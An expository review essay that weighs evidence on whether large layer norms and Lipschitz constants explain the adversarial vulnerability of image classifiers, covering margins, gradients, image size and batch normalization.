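Researchers commonly expect networks with smaller Lipschitz constants to be more robust. Dirksen and colleagues give this expectation as one reason to study the constant. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, write that a larger constant indicates higher vulnerability. To get from layer norms to vulnerability, however, one needs a chain of inferences, which Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, wrote out. In condensed form it runs:

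1. The layer norms are large, so the network's Lipschitz constant is large.
2. The Lipschitz constant is large, so the network is steep near real images.
3. The network is steep near real images, so small perturbations change its predictions.

Liang and Huang reject the first two inferences. The third is incomplete because it leaves out the margin.

### Large norms without a steep network

Liang and Huang prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0. The dead-unit network is another example. Such examples are contrived, but in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) found a more natural reason for a large product. A function that changes slope many times needs a large product even if it is never steep.

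Suppose a network with one input and one hidden ReLU layer computes a zigzag with 100 turns, whose slope alternates between 1 and −1. The slope changes by 2 at each turn. A hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a can change the slope only once, by |aw|, so the values of |aw| across all hidden units must add up to at least 200. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two layer norms is then at least 200, although the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. Huster and colleagues prove a similar limit for networks of any depth, with changes measured by their largest coordinate instead of their Euclidean length. A classifier with a winding decision boundary could therefore have a large product without being steep anywhere.

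### Steep, but not near the data

Robustness on real images restricts a network only near those images. Liang and Huang assume that any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, and prove that some network then classifies every image correctly under all perturbations up to ε. They also prove that such a network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, since there is no limit on how steep it can be elsewhere.

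The assumption is plausible for common datasets. Huster and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. This distance was at least 4.06 for 95% of images in MNIST and at least 4.58 for 95% of images in CIFAR-10. Half of 4.58 is about 16 times the radius of 36/255 that papers on certified robustness often use for CIFAR-10.

These results concern networks that could exist but that ordinary training may not find. Ordinary classifiers are probably steep near their data, as their adversarial examples and their Jacobians at real images suggest, but the layer norms add no evidence for this.

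### Margins and the scale of the scores

Rescaling a network's scores changes its Lipschitz constant and its margins by the same factor but leaves its decisions unchanged. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, therefore call the Lipschitz explanation of adversarial examples incomplete. In their view, the constant matters only during training, when the scale of the scores affects how the loss distributes penalties across the training examples.

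Class scores can also be very sensitive to the input without affecting the prediction. Adding 1,000 times the brightness of one pixel to every class score makes each score very sensitive to that pixel but leaves the differences between scores unchanged. Dividing by the margin does not correct for this, so one has to bound the differences between scores directly, as Leino and colleagues do.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness either. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at a point, yet an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant in a ball around it. An image's vulnerability depends on its margin relative to the classifier's sensitivity around it.

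The effect of dividing by the margin is easiest to see during training. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or batch normalization, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The product of the spectral norms kept rising, while the excess risk (test error minus training error) levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth.

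A likely reason is that a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, even after it has classified every training image correctly. In an eight-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by 1.05 multiplies the scores, the margins and the product by 1.05⁸, or about 1.48, but leaves every prediction and adversarial example the same. The certified radius is the margin divided by the product, apart from a factor of √2, so it doesn't change either. The product can therefore rise without weakening the certificate.

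Raw margins were no more informative than raw products, since the margin distributions looked similar for networks trained on correct and random labels. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky then divided each margin by the scale of the data and by a "spectral complexity", which is the product multiplied by a correction for how the weights are distributed. These normalized margins were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels, which fits the greater difficulty of its task.

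This is good evidence that the normalized product carries information about generalization, but it isn't evidence about robustness, because the experiments measured errors on unaltered images and did not attack the networks. Normalizing removes only the effect of scale, so the ratio still includes the slack from misaligned layers and closed gates.

### Linear classifiers in the 2013 paper

If large changes in the output came mainly from layers compounding each other's stretching, a classifier with a single layer should be much harder to fool. Szegedy and colleagues had already attacked linear softmax classifiers, which multiply the pixels by one weight matrix, and small sigmoid networks. They measured the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the MNIST training set to zero. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and multiplying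 it by 28 gives the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

| Classifier | Weight decay λ | Training error | Test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻⁴ | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear | 10⁻² | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear | 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
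| Autoencoder features (400 units) with softmax | 10⁻⁶ | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The linear classifier with the least weight decay was about as easy to fool as the two deeper networks, requiring more distortion than one and less than the other. The autoencoder network has one more layer than the linear classifier but required 39% more distortion. Adversarial examples can therefore occur without compounding across layers.

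We cannot determine from the table whether compounding makes vulnerability worse, because the classifiers differ in accuracy. The deeper networks fitted every training image, including those close to another class, while the linear classifiers misclassified between 7% and 21% of them. An image that is already misclassified needs no distortion, so if the averages include such images as zeros, they somewhat understate how robust the linear classifiers were on the images they got right. No linear classifier in the table has a test error near 1.6%, so there is no pair with equal accuracy to compare.

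Weight decay complicates the comparison further. It was weaker in the deeper networks, and among the linear classifiers more of it went with more distortion and more errors. This looks like support for small norms, but the reason can't simply be that the weights were smaller. For a linear classifier, the distance from an image to the boundary between its class y and a rival j is

(score of y − score of j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖,

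where w_y and w_j are the weight vectors of the two classes. Shrinking all weights and biases by the same factor leaves this distance unchanged. Strong weight decay must therefore have moved the boundaries, and in doing so it also raised the test error to 20%.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues made a similar comparison on a far larger scale. They sampled thousands of fully connected and convolutional architectures for MNIST, added large ImageNet models, and measured how much accuracy each network lost under the fast gradient sign method at perturbation size ε. For small ε, the drop in accuracy grew roughly in proportion to ε, as a power of ε with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.3, in both linear and deep models.

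Their explanation uses the same ratio of margin to sensitivity. For small perturbations the scores change almost linearly, so the size needed to reach class j is approximately

(highest score − score of j) / (Γⱼ − Γ₁),

where Γⱼ and Γ₁ are the rates at which the attack changes the score of class j and the highest score. These rates come from the Jacobian at the image. Replacing them with their averages over the dataset still gave a good prediction for individual images, so much of the variation between images came from their score gaps. Many images have a very small gap between the two highest scores, and these are the first to fall.

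Cubuk and colleagues conclude that depth is not the reason adversarial examples are so common. Their conclusion is convincing as an account of why these examples exist in all these models. But two networks that follow the same power law can lose very different amounts of accuracy at a given ε, because the Jacobian sets the law's constant factor, and depth could still affect that factor.

### Gradients near the data

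Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, related vulnerability to the gradient of the loss at real images. To a first approximation, the worst perturbation of Euclidean norm ε raises the loss by ε times the norm of this gradient. They trained convolutional networks of one architecture on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalties at many strengths. They then attacked each network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a limit on the size of the perturbation. When they plotted vulnerability against the average gradient norm, the results for all the training methods lay almost on a single curve.

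Nobody has shown this kind of relationship for the product of layer norms. The loss gradient improves on the product because it describes the network at actual images and partly accounts for confidence, since the loss becomes flat when the correct class is far ahead. But it still depends on scale. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that rescaling all the weights changes the loss without changing the decisions. Their curve may therefore depend on comparing networks with the same architecture and similar training.

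They also calculated the gradients of networks with random weights. Under He initialization, the typical Euclidean length of a score's gradient doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d, or on how the layers connect. But if every pixel may change by a fixed amount, the Euclidean length of the perturbation grows as √d, and so does the change it can cause in the score. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples d and therefore doubles that change.

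At initialization, adversarial vulnerability depends on the size of the image and hardly at all on the architecture, but the product of the layers' spectral norms grows exponentially with depth.

The dependence on image size persisted after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The gradients and vulnerability grew about as predicted, while accuracy did not change. Adversarial training weakened the effect.

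In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) dispute that vulnerability inherently depends on image size. The trained networks in that experiment used batch normalization, which they consider a confounding factor. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on MNIST images of different sizes. Without batch normalization or weight decay, accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% at 28 pixels per side to 47.6% at 84. With weight decay, it was 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels. The theorem about initialization still holds, but training can remove the dependence it predicts.

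### Norms against measured robustness

Few studies compare layer norms directly with accuracy under attack, and none discussed here relates the product of those norms, divided by the margin, to robustness across a large set of networks.

The most favourable evidence comes from Liu and colleagues. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss under attack and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on the 10,000 easiest images, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 chosen at random. They then estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant.

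| Training images | Upper bound, trained at ε = 2/255 | Upper bound, trained at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 59,100 | 145,400 |
| Random 10,000 | 289,800 | 936,300 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 724,200 | 5,672,400 |

The bound ranks the training sets in the expected order. Adversarial training on the hardest images failed to produce robustness on test images. With random images, robustness deteriorated late in training, and with the easiest images it did not deteriorate.

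The same experiment contains evidence against using the bound as a measure of vulnerability. The bound rose during training even with the easiest images, where robustness held steady. It was also larger in networks trained against larger perturbations, although such training usually makes a network more robust to an attack of any given size. Liu and colleagues did not divide the bounds by margins, so part of the increase may reflect larger scores.

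Liang and Huang found no such agreement. They trained four types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, a cap on singular values, or one of two penalties on other layer norms. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 1/255. At the strongest setting of each method, accuracy under attack was 1.8 to 17 percentage points lower than without regularization in all 16 combinations of network and method. Milder settings gave mixed results. For instance, capping the singular values of a ResNet at 1.5 raised its accuracy under attack from 37.0% to 43.2%.

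They also found that adversarially trained networks were far more robust than ordinary ones, even though their layer norms were similar or larger.

Both findings are evidence against the idea that small layer norms make a network robust, but weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Three of the four architectures normally use batch normalization. If a convolution precedes a normalization layer, multiplying its weights by any constant has almost no effect on the output, because the normalization divides the constant out. The norm of such a convolution alone is therefore a poor measure of how much the two layers together stretch a perturbation. Liang and Huang also compared norms layer by layer without relating them to margins.

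*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) derives an upper bound for networks with random Gaussian weights that grows with width, and exponentially with depth. The bound suggests that larger networks should be less robust, but the paper notes that adversarial training works better with larger ones. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that larger networks were also more robust without adversarial training. They trained each architecture in ten sizes and checked that their attacks had not failed for technical reasons. When Cubuk and colleagues searched automatically through tens of thousands of architectures, accuracy under attack correlated strongly with ordinary accuracy and only weakly with size.

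Network size is an imperfect measure of the product of spectral norms, because training changes the weights. Khromov and Singh found that the product can fall again once a network is wide enough. These studies therefore contradict a prediction drawn from the bound, but they don't test the bound itself.

Within a single network, the product is the same for every image, so it cannot distinguish vulnerable images from robust ones. Xu and Sivaranjani used a product of 236.4 as the baseline for their certified radii, and all the differences between the resulting radii come from the margins. For their main comparison, between an ordinary and a robustly trained network, they used local bounds and matched each one to the failure rate under attacks of the same radius.

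### The case for the norm-based account

Adversarial examples do prove that a network is sensitive relative to its margins. If a perturbation r changes the class of an image with margin m, the scores must have moved by at least m/√2, so the network stretched that perturbation by a factor of at least

m / (√2‖r‖).

This argument reverses the one for the certified radius. It gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant near the image, which the layer spectral norms cannot provide.

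The limit can be very small, however. Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.0065 for 64 adversarial examples on AlexNet. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is a Euclidean length of about 2.5. With a margin of 10, such a perturbation would imply a stretch of at least 2.8. The margin would have to be around 2.8 million to imply a stretch as large as the product of AlexNet's layer norms, about 793,000, assuming that the norms refer to the same pixel scale. The adversarial examples therefore require far less sensitivity than the product allows.

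A second argument is that constraining the norms can make networks more robust, as in Parseval networks, GloRo networks and the more tightly bounded of the two small networks of Newhouse and colleagues. In the MNIST experiments of Galloway and colleagues, weight decay raised accuracy under attack from 53.2% to 87.9% at 56 pixels per side and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

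But constraining the norms during training produces a different function. The new function may be more robust because its boundaries lie further from the data, because it doesn't depend on some features of the images, or because it is less steep. The improvement in robustness therefore shows that the constraint is useful, but not that large norms made the original network vulnerable. The same kind of constraint also lowered robustness in many of Liang and Huang's networks.

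Uneven rescaling of hidden units, by contrast, changes the norms but not the function the network computes. It can raise the product of the norms a millionfold without changing any adversarial example, so large norms alone can't be the cause of the vulnerability.

Penalizing the product also has limits. Huster and colleagues did so in an MNIST network with 500 hidden units. The certified region grew at first, but stronger penalties reduced ordinary accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging it. The region remained far smaller than the distances between classes would allow, and adding layers helped only a little. They attribute these results to the limited set of functions that a network with a small product can represent.

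Barsbey and colleagues give the most specific account of how large norms could do harm. They studied compressible networks, where a few units or singular values dominate each layer. For a fixed sum of squared weights, concentrating the weights in this way raises the spectral norm. A matrix with only one nonzero singular value has ten times the spectral norm of a matrix with the same sum spread equally over 100 singular values. An attacker can then aim the perturbation at the few dominant directions.

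They made networks more compressible in several ways and found them less robust, even after adversarial training. Attacks exploited the sensitive directions, and in one example a perturbation that had failed to move an image across the boundary in the ordinary network grew dramatically inside the compressible one. This goes well beyond the 2013 table because they tracked perturbations through the network and saw them grow where the theory predicts. But the experiment shows only what happens when training concentrates the weights. To find out whether dominant directions account for the adversarial examples of a given ordinary network, one would have to trace the perturbations in that network.

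A third argument comes from batch normalization, which during training rescales each unit's input using the mean and spread over a batch of examples. Earlier theoretical work found that stacking many such layers in a random network makes gradients grow exponentially with depth. Galloway and colleagues compared networks with and without batch normalization. The table gives accuracy under attacks that limit the change to each input value, and the limit differs by dataset.

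| Network and dataset | Ordinary accuracy, without → with | Accuracy under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet (top five classes) | 90.4% → 91.5% | 32.8% → 22.0% |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 98.0% → 97.9% | 66.7% → 22.9% |

The loss of robustness is large and consistent, but exponential growth across many layers does not fully explain it, because the MNIST network lost the most robustness with only one normalized layer. Robustness also did not fall steadily with depth in normalized VGG networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 40.6% with 8 layers, 43.8% with 11, 28.5% with 13 and 30.0% with 19.

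Without batch normalization, the effect of depth depended on the experiment. Fully connected networks on MNIST became more robust as they got deeper, while VGG networks on CIFAR-10 dropped from 55.6% with 8 layers to 40.3% with 13. Galloway and colleagues suggest that normalization discards information about the relative distances between inputs, which would harm robustness regardless of the layer norms. They changed the architecture, retrained the networks and measured the result, which is good evidence that batch normalization can cause vulnerability. They did not compute the networks' spectral norms, so the experiments don't show whether the less robust networks had larger products of those norms.
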